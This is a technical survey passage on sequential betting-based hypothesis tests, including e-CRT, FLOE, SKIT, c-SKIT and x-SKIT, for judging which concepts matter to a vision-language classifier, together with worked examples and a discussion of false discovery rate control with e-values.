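Shaer and colleagues made several changes to increase power. They averaged the payoff over several substitutes per observation, 20 in their main experiments, which reduced the randomness from drawing substitutes and raised power by up to about 20 percentage points. They also ran the game with several batch sizes at once and averaged the wealths. For real data with outliers, they replaced the payoff of ±1 with tanh(20(q̃ − q)/max(q, q̃)), which is closer to zero when the errors are nearly equal. For example, errors of 0.0100 and 0.0105 give a payoff of 0.74 instead of 1.

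In simulations with 20 variables, the fixed-sample test had more power than the sequential test in small samples, but the two were about equally powerful with more than 1,000 observations. The sequential test had more power than versions of the fixed-sample test that correct for repeated looks at the data. It also needs much less computation because it keeps updating one model, whereas the fixed-sample test required training 1,000 new models for each look.

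They then looked for mutations that make HIV resistant to the drug lopinavir, using 1,555 samples and 150 mutations. For one mutation known to have a major effect, the test stopped after 240 samples, or 15% of the data. For another such mutation, wealth had reached only 6.5 when the samples ran out. This isn't enough to reject at α = 0.05, but a researcher with new samples could continue the test from there.

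In another experiment, they tested which of 457 stocks affect the daily return of a fund that invests in technology companies. They had 2,421 days of data and used the first 500 to train the model and estimate the distribution of each stock's return given the others. The test rejected the null hypothesis for Apple on day 580, after 80 days of betting. The fixed-sample test also found Apple important, with a p-value of 0.005, but used all 2,421 days. The sequential test did worse for AMD, with a final wealth of only 4.6, while the fixed-sample p-value was 0.015.

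The sequential test also rejected for 13 stocks outside the technology sector. For two of them, both in health care, wealth rose above 30 even though the fixed-sample p-values were 0.308 and 0.662. With nearly 400 such stocks and α = 0.05, the guarantee allows about 20 false alarms. Some of the 13 may be genuine findings, because Shaer and colleagues used current sector membership for data that go back to 2013. The guarantee requires independent draws, and they concede that daily returns are not independent. The experiment therefore shows how to use the test but is weak evidence that its error control works in practice.

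Peter Grünwald, Alexander Henzi and Tyron Lardy independently developed another sequential test under the model-X assumption. Their test multiplies likelihood ratios instead of comparing errors. Shaer and colleagues found it more powerful when a model could learn the outcome's distribution well, as in a linear problem, and less powerful in a problem with complicated interactions.

### Newer ways to choose the stake

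Like the online Newton step from the previous section, a rule called GRAPA sets the stake from past payoffs, using the constant stake that would have earned the most so far. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, object that early payoffs predict the next one poorly because they came from witness functions learned from few observations, and the current witness function is usually better.

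Their method, FLOE, therefore calculates what each earlier observation would have paid if it had arrived last. It leaves out observation i, learns the witness function from all the others, and computes the payoff Vᵢ for the one left out. With n earlier observations, the next stake is the λ between 0 and just under 1 that maximizes

(1/n) Σ ln(1 + λVᵢ)

These hypothetical payoffs determine only the stake. The real payoff in the next round comes from a witness function learned beforehand, so the game remains fair.

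If the first four payoffs are −0.3, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, they add up to zero, so GRAPA stakes nothing. If the recalculated payoffs are −0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, FLOE stakes almost everything. This is too risky after four observations, and Xu and colleagues found that early estimates of this kind often lead to losses. They added a limit that keeps the stake small while the estimated MMD is uncertain and relaxes as data accumulate.

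Xu and colleagues ran each test 1,000 times on several two-sample problems. One was to distinguish photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, from those in a newer replacement for its test set. With the limit, FLOE did at least as well as every competitor, and on some problems it improved on the online Newton step and GRAPA by more than 5%. They had chosen the kernel widths to suit the online Newton step, so the comparison did not favour their own method. Without the limit, FLOE was usually only slightly worse, but on one problem the limit increased power by almost 10%.

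They also combined FLOE with SKIT's payoff and tested the combination on three independence problems, one of which used simulated brain cells of a rat exploring a box. The combination had more power than the online Newton step, GRAPA and an average over all constant stakes, even without the limit. The method assumes the observations could have arrived in any order. If the population drifts, the recalculated payoffs may be misleading and the stakes may be poor, which would reduce power but not cause more false alarms.

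## Three tests of concept importance (2024)

Podkopaev and colleagues designed SKIT, and Shaer and colleagues designed e-CRT, for data in general rather than for explaining classifiers. In a NeurIPS 2024 paper, Teneggi and Sulam applied SKIT to concept scores and built two more tests on the same betting scheme. c-SKIT checks whether a concept still matters once the auditor knows the scores of the other concepts, and x-SKIT checks whether it matters for a single image.

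### The null hypotheses

Suppose an auditor has a list of m concepts with vectors c₁, …, c_m. A random photograph has an embedding H, an output Ŷ = g(H), and a score Z_j = ⟨c_j, H⟩ for each concept. Each of the three readings of "Do the stripes matter?" from the first section now becomes a null hypothesis. For importance over the whole population it is

H₀ (global): Ŷ ⊥ Z_j

where ⊥ means "is independent of". If this is true, knowing how much of concept j a photograph contains does not help to predict the output.

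For importance beyond the other concepts, let Z_{−j} stand for all the scores except Z_j. The null hypothesis is

H₀ (global conditional): Ŷ ⊥ Z_j | Z_{−j}

If this is true, someone who already knows the other m − 1 scores learns nothing more about the output from Z_j. The result can be surprising when two concepts are close in meaning, such as "meat" and "meat teeth", which Teneggi and Sulam both tested for tigers. If the text encoder gives two such phrases nearly the same vector, each score adds almost no information to the other, and the test may find neither concept important even if the output depends strongly on what they have in common.

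The null hypothesis for a single image takes a little more work to state. Let z be the list of scores of the photograph in question, and let C be any set of concepts. Among all embeddings in the population, consider only those that have the photograph's own scores for the concepts in C. Let H̃_C be a random embedding from this group, and let Ŷ_C = g(H̃_C) be its output. The auditor picks a concept j and a set S of other concepts, and the null hypothesis is

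H₀ (local conditional): Ŷ_{S∪{j}} and Ŷ_S have the same distribution

Under this null hypothesis, once the photograph's scores for S are fixed, also fixing its score for j does not change the distribution of possible outputs. SHAP-XRT's null hypothesis has the same form, but it fixes input features, such as image quadrants, instead of concept scores.

This hypothesis uses only the photograph's scores for S and j, not its embedding or the classifier's output for it, so two photographs with the same scores for these concepts always get the same answer. The answer also depends on S. Stripes may matter given grass but not given hooves, so a statement that stripes are important for a photograph is incomplete unless it names S.

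### Why right angles do not settle the matter

Ŷ and Z_j can be independent even though both are functions of the same embedding. With a linear head, Ŷ = ⟨w, H⟩, checking whether the class vector w is orthogonal to the concept vector c cannot replace the test. Teneggi and Sulam prove that in three or more dimensions, neither orthogonality nor independence implies the other.

The first half of the proof uses embeddings spread evenly over the unit sphere, with w and c as two of the coordinate axes. If an embedding scores 0.9 on one axis, it can score at most √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44 on any perpendicular axis, so one score carries information about the other.

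This example proves the point but doesn't show how strong such a dependence is in practice. Because the squared coordinates add up to a constant, any two of them have a correlation of −1/(d − 1). That is −0.5 in three dimensions but only −0.0013 in the 768 dimensions of CLIP's ViT-L/14, where an auditor would need several million photographs to detect it. In real collections, the way the photographs cluster matters far more. If embeddings followed a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, the two scores would be independent exactly when wᵀΣc = 0. The angle between w and c would determine whether the scores are independent only if the embeddings varied equally in all directions, which they don't in a collection where zebras usually stand on grass.

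The second half of the proof requires a population in which the scores are independent even though w and c are not perpendicular. In a small example with invented numbers, the stripes vector is (1, 0, 0), the zebra vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and four kinds of photograph are equally common.

| Embedding | Zebra score | Stripes score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.2, 0.775) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| (−0.6, 0.7, 0.387) | 0.2 | −0.6 |
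| (0.6, −0.7, 0.387) | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| (−0.6, 0.2, 0.775) | −0.2 | −0.6 |

All four embeddings have length 1. The inner product of the two vectors is 0.6, yet a photograph with a lot of stripes is as likely to have the higher zebra score as one with few. Teneggi and Sulam's general construction pairs each embedding that has a stripes score of η with one that has a score of −η and the same class score. The third dimension makes this possible. On a circle, only two embeddings have any given stripes score, and apart from one special angle, none of them match.

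The lemma also bears on the conditional null hypothesis. Twenty concept vectors span at most 20 of CLIP's 768 dimensions, so the class vector usually has a part r that is perpendicular to all of them. The output of a linear head is then

Ŷ = β₁Z₁ + … + β_m Z_m + ⟨r, H⟩

A concept bottleneck model has no remainder term ⟨r, H⟩, so a zero coefficient is enough to show that the model does not use the concept. Here, the coefficient β_j is not enough, because the remainder may vary with Z_j even though r is perpendicular to c_j. The remainder may strengthen, weaken or replace the effect of β_j, so the auditor has to look at photographs to determine whether the concept matters.

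### Betting on the global null hypothesis

For the global null hypothesis, Teneggi and Sulam use SKIT, which swaps the outputs of two photographs and bets that a witness function can distinguish real pairs from swapped ones. To compute the payoff, they add the function's values for the two real pairs, subtract its values for the two swapped pairs, and pass the result through tanh. Unlike Podkopaev and colleagues, they don't divide the witness function by the estimated MMD. In the previous section's example round, this gives a payoff of 0.55 instead of 0.72.

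c-SKIT and x-SKIT also omit the division, which makes them slower to reject when the dependence is weak. Their average payoff is then roughly the square of the MMD between the two distributions under comparison. If the MMD is 0.1, the average payoff is about 0.01. Even a bettor who stakes everything in each round then increases the logarithm of wealth by at most about 0.01 per round, and needs some 300 rounds to reach a wealth of 20. When the dependence is strong, omitting the division hardly matters.

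### c-SKIT step by step

c-SKIT combines SKIT's kernels with the substitute scores of the conditional randomization test. It bets that photographs with their real scores for concept j look different from the same photographs with substitutes. Wealth starts at 1 and the stake at 0, and round t goes as follows:

1. From the earlier rounds, the auditor computes a witness function ρ.
2. The next photograph arrives, with its output ŷ, its score z_j for the concept under test, and its other scores z_{−j}.
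3. The sampler draws a substitute score z̃_j from the distribution of concept j given z_{−j}. It does not use ŷ or z_j.
4. The payoff is κ_t = tanh(ρ(ŷ, z_j, z_{−j}) − ρ(ŷ, z̃_j, z_{−j})).
5. The wealth becomes K_t = K_{t−1}(1 + λ_t κ_t).
6. If K_t is at least 1/α, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis and records t as the rejection time. Otherwise, the online Newton step sets the next stake.

The witness function is the difference between two average similarities. One average runs over the earlier photographs with their real scores, the other over the same photographs with their substitutes:

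ρ(ŷ, z_j, z_{−j}) = (1/(t − 1)) Σᵢ k(ŷᵢ, ŷ) × k(z_{−j,i}, z_{−j}) × [k(z_{j,i}, z_j) − k(z̃_{j,i}, z_j)]

The first two factors give most weight to earlier photographs whose output and other concepts resemble those of the new one. The bracket is positive if z_j looks more like a real score than a substitute, judging by those photographs.

Suppose the auditor tests stripes given grass and has seen one photograph so far, with a zebra score of 0.8, a grass score of 0.2 and a stripes score of 0.7. The sampler drew a substitute stripes score of 0.1 for it. The new photograph scores 0.9 for zebra, 0.1 for grass and 0.8 for stripes, and its substitute stripes score is 0.2. With a Gaussian kernel of width 0.3, the first two factors are both 0.946, and their product is 0.895.

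- Real score: 0.895 × (0.946 − 0.066) ≈ 0.79
- Substitute: 0.895 × (0.249 − 0.946) ≈ −0.62

The payoff in this second round is tanh(1.41) ≈ 0.89, so a stake of 0.5 would multiply wealth by 1.44. The first payoff is always 0 because there are no earlier photographs to learn from, so the stake is still 0 in round two. Wealth therefore can't change until round three, which has the first nonzero stake.

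The pseudocode lets the stake rise to 1, while the version in the section on betting capped it at 1/2. It also adds each correction to a_t instead of to the previous stake, which looks like a misprint. The difference inside the tanh can't exceed 2, so a payoff is at most 0.96 and wealth can't quite double in a round. At α = 0.05, c-SKIT therefore needs at least five rounds of betting and can't reject before round seven.

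In their experiments with vision-language models, Teneggi and Sulam set the kernel widths for SKIT and c-SKIT to the 90th percentile of the distances between observations. Two observations at that distance have a similarity of e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. A narrow kernel would work badly in c-SKIT because two photographs are rarely close in all nineteen other scores, so the second factor would be near zero for almost every earlier photograph.

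### Why c-SKIT is valid

c-SKIT is fair by the same symmetry as e-CRT. If the null hypothesis is true and the sampler is exact, then for a photograph with a given output and given other scores, the real score and the substitute are independent draws from one distribution. Exchanging them reverses the sign of the payoff without changing any probabilities, so the payoff averages zero and the false alarm rate is at most α.

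The published proof gives this argument in one line: the real triplet and the triplet with the substitute have the same distribution and are exchangeable. Exchangeability matters because equal distributions alone would not make the game fair. Suppose two numbers (a, b) are equally likely to be (1, 2), (2, 3) or (3, 1). Each number is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, but the payoff tanh(a − b) averages −0.19, so a bettor who took the other side would profit on average. In c-SKIT the two triplets share a photograph's output and its other scores, so they are not independent. They are exchangeable only because the sampler draws the substitute separately.

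The e-CRT of Shaer and colleagues bets on prediction errors instead of kernel similarities, so the two tests can disagree. Suppose that, given grass, stripes don't change the average zebra score but increase the score's variance. The best prediction then doesn't depend on stripes, so the real stripes score and its substitute give the same error, and e-CRT gains no evidence. c-SKIT with a Gaussian kernel compares whole distributions and can detect the difference. But a predictive model may detect a strong relation among twenty scores faster than a kernel that can only compare photographs with each other.

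### x-SKIT step by step

x-SKIT answers the question about a single image, and it is the only one of the three tests in which no new photographs arrive. The auditor supplies the scores z of the photograph, the concept j and the set S. The sampler then produces the data. In each round:

1. From the outputs of earlier rounds, the auditor computes a witness function ρ.
2. The sampler draws one embedding that has the photograph's scores for S and for j, and a separate one that has its scores for S only.
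3. The head g turns the two embeddings into outputs ŷ₁ (with j fixed) and ŷ₀ (without).
4. The payoff is tanh(ρ(ŷ₁) − ρ(ŷ₀)).
5. The auditor updates the wealth and either rejects at 1/α or sets the next stake, as in c-SKIT.

Here the witness function needs only one kernel, because it compares single numbers. ρ(ŷ) is the average similarity of ŷ to the earlier outputs with j fixed, minus its average similarity to the earlier outputs without j fixed. The proof of validity is also simpler because the two embeddings are drawn separately. If the null hypothesis is true, ŷ₁ and ŷ₀ are therefore independent and have the same distribution, so exchanging them does not change their joint distribution.

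The test detects any difference between the two distributions, unlike SHAP-XRT, which is one-sided. A concept counts as important if fixing it raises the outputs, lowers them, or changes only their variability.

Each round requires only computing time, so the auditor could run millions of them for a single photograph. The number of rounds therefore needs more careful choice than in the other two tests. If fixing stripes shifts the outputs even very slightly, a long enough test will correctly reject the null hypothesis. But the extra rounds only draw more samples from the same sampler, so they add no new evidence about the world. Teneggi and Sulam stopped x-SKIT after 200 rounds. By the estimate above, a test of this length will usually fail to detect an MMD below about 0.12.

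### Stripes, given grass, in one photograph

The toy photograph from the first section has the embedding (0.48, 0.64, 0.60), a stripes score of 0.80, a grass score of about 0.10 and a zebra score of 0.91. With S = {grass} and j = stripes, the question is whether the amount of stripes in the photograph affects its zebra score beyond what the amount of grass already implies. If the population's embeddings are spread evenly over the unit sphere, one can work out both distributions exactly.

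When only the grass score is fixed, the possible embeddings form a circle. Because the zebra vector is perpendicular to the grass vector, the zebra score is 0.995 × cos θ, where θ is a random angle. The zebra score ranges from −0.995 to 0.995, averages zero, and exceeds 0.90 in 14% of draws.

Fixing the stripes score at 0.80 as well leaves two equally likely embeddings. One is the photograph's own, with a zebra score of 0.91. The other is its mirror image, (0.84, 0.37, 0.40), with a zebra score of 0.99. The two distributions differ, so the null hypothesis is false.

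Suppose the first four rounds produce these outputs:

| Round | Grass and stripes fixed | Only grass fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.99 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.91 | −0.95 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

The auditor calculates the payoff of round four from the six outputs of rounds one to three. With a kernel of width 0.3, the output 0.99 has an average similarity of 0.98 to the three outputs in the middle column and 0.21 to the three on the right, so ρ(0.99) = 0.77. For the output 0.30, the averages are 0.11 and 0.16, so ρ(0.30) = −0.05. The payoff is tanh(0.82) ≈ 0.67, so a stake of 0.5 multiplies wealth by 1.34.

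If round four had instead produced 0.91 with stripes fixed and 0.95 without, the payoff would have been −0.03 and the same stake would have reduced the wealth by 1.5%. Losses stay small here because the outputs without stripes are seldom more typical of striped photographs than the real outputs are. A bettor who knew both distributions and staked everything would multiply wealth by about 1.5 in a typical round and reach 20 after seven or eight rounds. x-SKIT has to learn the distributions, which takes only a few more rounds, so it would still find the stripes important very quickly.

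x-SKIT would also reject in the reverse case, with S = {stripes} and j = grass, even though the zebra vector is perpendicular to the grass vector and the photograph shows almost no grass. With only the stripes score fixed at 0.80, the zebra score ranges from 0.39 to 0.99. Fixing the grass score at 0.10 as well leaves only two possible values, 0.91 and 0.99. Grass matters here because the stripes and grass vectors in this example point partly in opposite directions. An embedding with a stripes score of 0.80 must have a grass score between −0.91 and 0.14, so the photograph's 0.10 is close to the maximum. Among embeddings with that stripes score, a higher grass score tends to go with a higher zebra score.

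Using only three dimensions exaggerates the effect, because two scores then almost determine the embedding. With 768 dimensions, fixing twenty scores leaves much of the embedding undetermined. Still, the example shows that "important given stripes" refers to a comparison with other embeddings that have the same stripes score, not to how much grass a person would see in the picture.

### Drawing a substitute score

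Exact samplers exist in simulations. For real photographs, nobody knows the distribution of one concept score given nineteen others, so Teneggi and Sulam estimate it from a bank of photographs whose embeddings and concept scores they have already computed. To draw a substitute for a new photograph, their sampler for c-SKIT first weights every photograph in the bank by its closeness to the new one in the other scores:

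wᵢ = φ((z_{−j,i} − z_{−j}) / ν)

where φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution and ν is a width. It then picks a photograph with a probability proportional to its weight, takes that photograph's score for concept j, and adds a little normally distributed noise. A standard formula, Scott's factor, sets the amount of noise. Statisticians call the resulting distribution a weighted kernel density estimate.

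Suppose the auditor wants a substitute stripes score for a photograph whose grass score is 0.10, the bank holds four photographs, and ν = 0.2. Only relative weights matter, so the closest photograph can have a weight of 1.

| Photograph | Grass score | Stripes score | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 43% |
| B | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 42% |
| C | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 14% |
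| D | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.5% |

Most substitutes will be close to 0.75 or 0.20, the scores of the two photographs with a similar amount of grass. Photograph D shows too much grass to influence them.

The width ν decides how similar a photograph must be to count. Different concepts have different distributions, so a fixed width would use many photographs for one concept and few for another. Teneggi and Sulam instead fix the effective number of photographs,

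n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

and adjust ν to reach it. With equal weights, n_eff is simply the size of the bank. In the example it is 2.6, a little more than the two photographs that do most of the work.

Teneggi and Sulam chose n_eff = 2,000 for all their experiments on real photographs with this sampler. If the bank consists of the 9,469 training images in Imagenette, one of their collections, a substitute effectively comes from about a fifth of all the images, which is a loose notion of "the same other scores". For a collection of animal photographs with 29,841 training images, the share is about 7%. They point out that a larger n_eff weakens the conditioning. In the extreme case, the weights are all equal, the sampler ignores the other concepts, and the test is no longer conditional. With a small n_eff, the substitutes come from a handful of photographs and the estimate becomes erratic. A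 later section covers how such errors affect the false alarm rate.

### Retrieving a real embedding

x-SKIT needs whole embeddings, and this is harder. Twenty concept scores give twenty equations for 768 unknown numbers, so countless vectors fit them, and most of these look nothing like the embedding of any photograph. A classifier's output for such a vector would tell the auditor little. At least the sampler doesn't have to produce an image, since the head acts directly on the embedding.

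Teneggi and Sulam solve the problem in two steps. First, they keep the photograph's scores for the concepts in S (and for j, where required) and draw the remaining scores with the density-based sampler, which gives a complete list of m scores. Then they search the bank for the real photograph whose scores are closest to this list and use its embedding, so the head only receives embeddings of real photographs.

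The drawback is that the fixed scores are now only approximate. If the auditor asks for a stripes score of 0.80 and a grass score of 0.10, the nearest photograph may have 0.74 and 0.13. The search measures distance over the whole list of concepts, so a good match in a dozen irrelevant concepts can outweigh a poor match in stripes. A larger bank of photographs reduces the problem, but a longer list of concepts makes it worse because close matches become rarer.

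Teneggi and Sulam used a simpler method for bird photographs that people had annotated with yes-or-no attributes such as "has orange bill". They replaced the concept scores with these annotations and drew at random from the images that matched the photograph exactly on the fixed attributes. This avoids the approximation but requires annotations.

They also considered sampling from a trained generative model, such as a variational autoencoder or a diffusion model. Once trained, such a model needs a constant amount of computation per draw, but it would have to learn a new distribution for every new list of concepts. With the bank of photographs, an auditor who replaces "grass" with "savannah" only needs to compute one new inner product per embedding.

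### What the tests cost

In all three tests, the bettor compares each new observation with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the rejection time τ. A c-SKIT run of 800 rounds involves about 320,000 comparisons between photographs, each covering the output and about twenty scores. Stopping after 80 rounds reduces the number to about 3,200. Because strong dependence leads to earlier rejection, it also takes fewer comparisons to detect.

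The samplers add their own computing time, T, which Teneggi and Sulam put at n² for estimating one conditional distribution from a bank of n photographs. c-SKIT has to estimate a new distribution in every round because the scores for the other concepts differ between photographs. x-SKIT conditions on the same photograph throughout, so it can reuse its estimate.

| Test | Data used in one round | What the sampler draws | Stated cost | Most rounds allowed |
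|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKIT | Two photographs | Nothing | τ² | 400 |
| c-SKIT | One photograph | A concept score, given the other scores | T × m × τ² | 800 |
| x-SKIT | No new photographs | Two embeddings, given some of the photograph's scores | T × τ² | 200 |

The stated computational complexities of c-SKIT and x-SKIT are valid but loose upper bounds, because they multiply the sampler's work by the work of the comparisons. The sampler runs a fixed number of times per round, regardless of how many rounds came before, so the two amounts of work should be added. For c-SKIT, this gives a tighter count of τT + mτ², where T is the computation needed for one estimate.

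c-SKIT needs less computation than the fixed-sample randomization test, mainly because it makes fewer draws. The fixed-sample test redraws the whole data set, typically about 100 times, before it can compute a p-value. c-SKIT draws one substitute per photograph, so it needs only about a hundredth as many draws even when it uses every photograph, and fewer when it stops early. Teneggi and Sulam ran their experiments on a single server with one 24-gigabyte graphics card and 96 processor cores.

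x-SKIT has a further cost that no efficient sampler removes. Each choice of S poses a different question, and with 14 concepts there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible sets for each concept. Testing all of them was out of the question. Teneggi and Sulam instead fixed the size of S at one, two or four concepts, drew sets of that size at random, and averaged the results over 100 tests. The average indicates how often a concept matters in the company of a few randomly chosen others. It can hide large differences between sets: if stripes mattered whenever S left out "hooves" and never when S included it, the average would not reveal the pattern, and an auditor who cares about one particular comparison has to choose S deliberately.

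## Testing and ranking many concepts (2022–2026)

An auditor checking twenty concepts runs twenty tests, and the 5% limit on the false alarm rate applies to each test separately. If the zebra score depends on none of the concepts and every test has a false alarm rate of exactly 5%, the auditor gets one false alarm on average. If the tests are also independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 64%.

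The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the wealth threshold by the number of tests, so 20 tests raise it from 20 to 400. By Ville's inequality, the wealth for an irrelevant concept reaches 400 with probability at most 1/400, so the probability of any false alarm across the 20 tests is at most 20/400 = 5%. Because ln 400 is twice ln 20, wealth that grows at a steady exponential rate takes about twice as many rounds to reach 400 as to reach 20.

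An auditor who can live with an occasional false finding on a long list may prefer to limit the false discovery rate. Let R be the number of concepts declared important and F the number of false findings among them. Then

FDR = E[F/R]

where F/R counts as 0 if there are no findings. One false finding among ten counts as 0.1, and a false finding on its own counts as 1. The FDR is an average over many hypothetical audits, so more than 5% of any particular list may still be false.

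### Rejecting the largest e-values

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR but requires p-values that are independent or positively dependent in a specific sense. Concept tests usually share photographs and the classifier's outputs, so nobody knows how their results depend on each other.

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020; journal version 2022) removed this requirement. Its procedure, e-BH, sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k largest are all at least m/(αk), and rejects the corresponding k null hypotheses. With m = 20 and α = 0.05, the threshold is 400 for one rejection, 200 for two, 133 for three, 100 for four, and so on down to 20 for twenty.

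Suppose the e-values are 900, 250, 140, 60 and 30, and the rest are lower. Three of them are at least 133, but there aren't four of at least 100 or five of at least 80, and no larger number of findings meets its bar either. The auditor therefore declares three concepts important. If the two highest e-values were 210 and 205, the auditor would declare both concepts important even though neither e-value reaches 400, because both reach 200, the bar for two findings.

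The proof takes only a few lines. Every rejected e-value eⱼ is at least m/(αR), so 1/R is at most αeⱼ/m. Each false finding adds 1/R to the share F/R, and therefore

F/R ≤ Σ αeⱼ/m

where the sum runs over all m₀ concepts whose null hypothesis is true. Each of these e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most αm₀/m. Dependence doesn't matter, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. The same argument fails for p-values because 1/p can have an infinite expected value.

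The argument works for any procedure in which every rejected e-value is at least m/(αR), a property called self-consistency. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) repeats the proof and notes that e-BH rejects at least as many hypotheses as any other self-consistent procedure.

Still, Lee and Ren (2024), in *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration*, describe e-BH's FDR as often far below the target, which reduces its power. This happens because an irrelevant concept with a wealth of 60 adds to the proof's bound on the FDR even when it doesn't become a finding. Wang and Ramdas let users multiply an e-value by a factor, often between 1.3 and 10 in stylized examples, if they know the e-value's distribution under the null hypothesis, but an auditor of concepts usually doesn't.

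The auditor also cannot lower the bars by dropping unpromising concepts after seeing their wealth. If the auditor cuts the list from twenty to ten in this way, Wang and Ramdas require halving α as well, so the bars stay at 10/(0.025k) = 400/k. A list that had ten concepts from the start would have bars of 200/k. The auditor may favour some concepts in advance by weighting their e-values, provided the weights add up to 20. For example, the e-value for grass can be multiplied by 2 if the other nineteen are each multiplied by 18/19.

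### The greedy procedure

Teneggi and Sulam don't use e-BH as it stands. Their greedy procedure takes the complete wealth history of every concept and works through the bars from the top:

1. Find the concept whose wealth reached 400 first and declare it important. If no concept ever reached 400, stop without any findings.
2. Among the remaining concepts, find the one that reached 200 first and add it.
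3. Continue with 133, 100 and the later bars until no remaining concept has reached the current one.

The individual tests must run longer than their pseudocode allows. As printed, SKIT, c-SKIT and x-SKIT stop as soon as wealth reaches 20. Wealth can't double in a single round, so a halted test ends below 40, which is too low for the greedy procedure to make its first pick. With e-BH, the threshold for ten findings is 40, so halted tests could yield findings only if at least eleven of the twenty concepts passed together.

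The greedy procedure is also stricter than e-BH. If the two highest wealths are 210 and 205, it stops at the first step because neither concept reached 400, whereas e-BH rejects both. When both procedures use the same wealths, e-BH rejects every concept the greedy procedure picks, because if there are R picks, each reached at least m/(αR).

### Looking back at past wealth

Teneggi and Sulam derive the FDR guarantee by combining the result on self-consistent procedures with the fact that a bettor's wealth is an e-value at any time. The wealth is an e-value only if the auditor chooses the time without knowing what comes later. Suppose the wealth for hooves reaches 200 in round 150 and then falls to 30, and the wealth for stripes reaches 400 in round 300. The auditor learns only in round 300 that the earlier 200 counts. The greedy procedure therefore goes back to a past high, but the highest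 wealth so far is not an e-value.

The proof doesn't cover this, and a contrived example shows that the FDR can exceed α. Suppose only one of the twenty concepts matters, and its wealth is certain to pass 400. Eighteen of the others form nine pairs, and the wealth of the last one stays at 1. Each pair has a 1/100 probability that both its wealths rise to 100, and otherwise both fall to 0. At most one pair rises. These bets are fair because the expected wealth is 100 × 1/100 = 1, the same as the starting wealth. If a pair rises, wealth then moves between its two concepts in small fair bets until one of them has all 200.

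The winner passes the second bar and becomes a false finding. A bettor who starts with 100 has a 3/4 chance of reaching 133 before going broke, and from there a 1/3 chance of losing everything. So in half of all cases, the loser once had 133 and passes the third bar even though it now has nothing. False findings then make up 2/3 of the list, compared with 1/2 otherwise, for an average of 7/12. Some pair rises in 9% of audits, so the FDR is 9% × 7/12 = 5.25%. Applying e-BH to all wealths at a single moment would give an FDR of at most 5% × 19/20 = 4.75%.

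Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, found a similar problem with e-BH. In their example, two true null hypotheses have dependent wealths, and applying e-BH to the highest wealth of each gives an FDR of about 1.08α. The example doesn't push the greedy procedure's FDR above α, because when every null hypothesis is true, the procedure's first pick requires one of the twenty wealths to reach 400, which has a probability of at most 5%. Its FDR can exceed α only when genuine findings have lowered the threshold.

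How much worse could it get? One divided by the highest wealth so far is a valid p-value, and this gives a bound for any dependence. If an irrelevant concept's highest wealth lies between 400/k and the next bar up, it can become a finding only on a list of at least k concepts, where it adds at most 1/k to the share of false findings. The probability of reaching 400/k is at most k/400, so in the worst case each of the twenty bands has a probability of 1/400. One concept then adds (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20)/400 to the FDR, and twenty add

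0.05 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20) ≈ 0.05 × 3.6 = 0.18

The greedy procedure at α = 0.05 therefore guarantees an FDR of at most 18%, not 5%, though typical FDRs are probably much lower. Tavyrikov and colleagues simulated 200 correlated tests with 2,000 observations each, and the FDR of e-BH stayed below the target even when it used the highest wealths. If the wealths of different concepts are independent, the highest wealths are safe to use at level α, because the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee applies to the resulting p-values.

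### Restoring the guarantee

An auditor who wants to keep the greedy procedure and a proven FDR of 5% can multiply every wealth threshold by about 3.6, which raises the first three to about 1,439, 720 and 480. If wealth grows by a constant percentage each round, reaching 1,439 takes only about 21% more rounds than reaching 400.

Another remedy is to transform the highest wealth M into an e-value with a function called an adjuster, such as √M − 1. Tavyrikov and colleagues prove that e-BH then controls the FDR under any dependence, but their simulations show an appreciable loss of power. To get an e-value of 400, M must be about 161,000 with this adjuster and about 46,000 with another of theirs, so higher thresholds work better for twenty concepts.

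A small change to the greedy procedure would avoid both corrections. After each pick, the auditor compares the remaining concepts' current and future wealths with the new bar and ignores their past highs. In the example, hooves would need a wealth of at least 200 in round 300 or later. The auditor decides whether to read a wealth using only the results so far, so the wealth at every pick is an e-value and the proof applies. However, a concept can miss the list because its wealth peaked too early.

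Applying e-BH to the wealths of a single round is also valid, and the auditor may choose the round as the tests proceed, for instance by stopping at the fifth finding. But the auditor can then lose a finding by collecting more data. Tavyrikov and colleagues describe such a case with two hypotheses, where the thresholds at α = 0.05 are 40 and 20. Suppose stripes have a wealth of 30 and hooves 15, and some rounds later the numbers are reversed. Neither concept passes at either round, although both would have passed if the auditor had stopped the test for stripes at 30 and continued the one for hooves. They argue that researchers should never have to regret collecting more data, so they prefer to use the highest wealth and accept the adjustment this requires.

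Even a single reading requires some care with the order of the photographs. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives an example with two streams of fair coin tosses, where the second always shows the first's next toss. A bettor on the first stream starts with 1 and stakes half their wealth on heads each time. After the first toss, the auditor looks at the second stream and allows another bet only if it will win. The bettor ends with 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 or 0.5, each with probability 1/4. The average is 1.25, above the limit of 1 for an e-value, so this wealth is not an e-value, although each stream on its own is a fair game.

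The same leak could occur if the test for stripes had already used photographs that the test for grass will use later. It can't occur if all tests use the same new photographs in each round and the photographs are independent draws, because the next payoff then averages zero regardless of any test's results so far. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. If the condition fails, the bound with the factor of 3.6 still holds for e-BH.

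### Does faster rejection mean greater importance?

Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by rejection time, but acknowledge that statistical guarantees on these times are an open question. FDR control applies to which concepts are on the list, not to their order.

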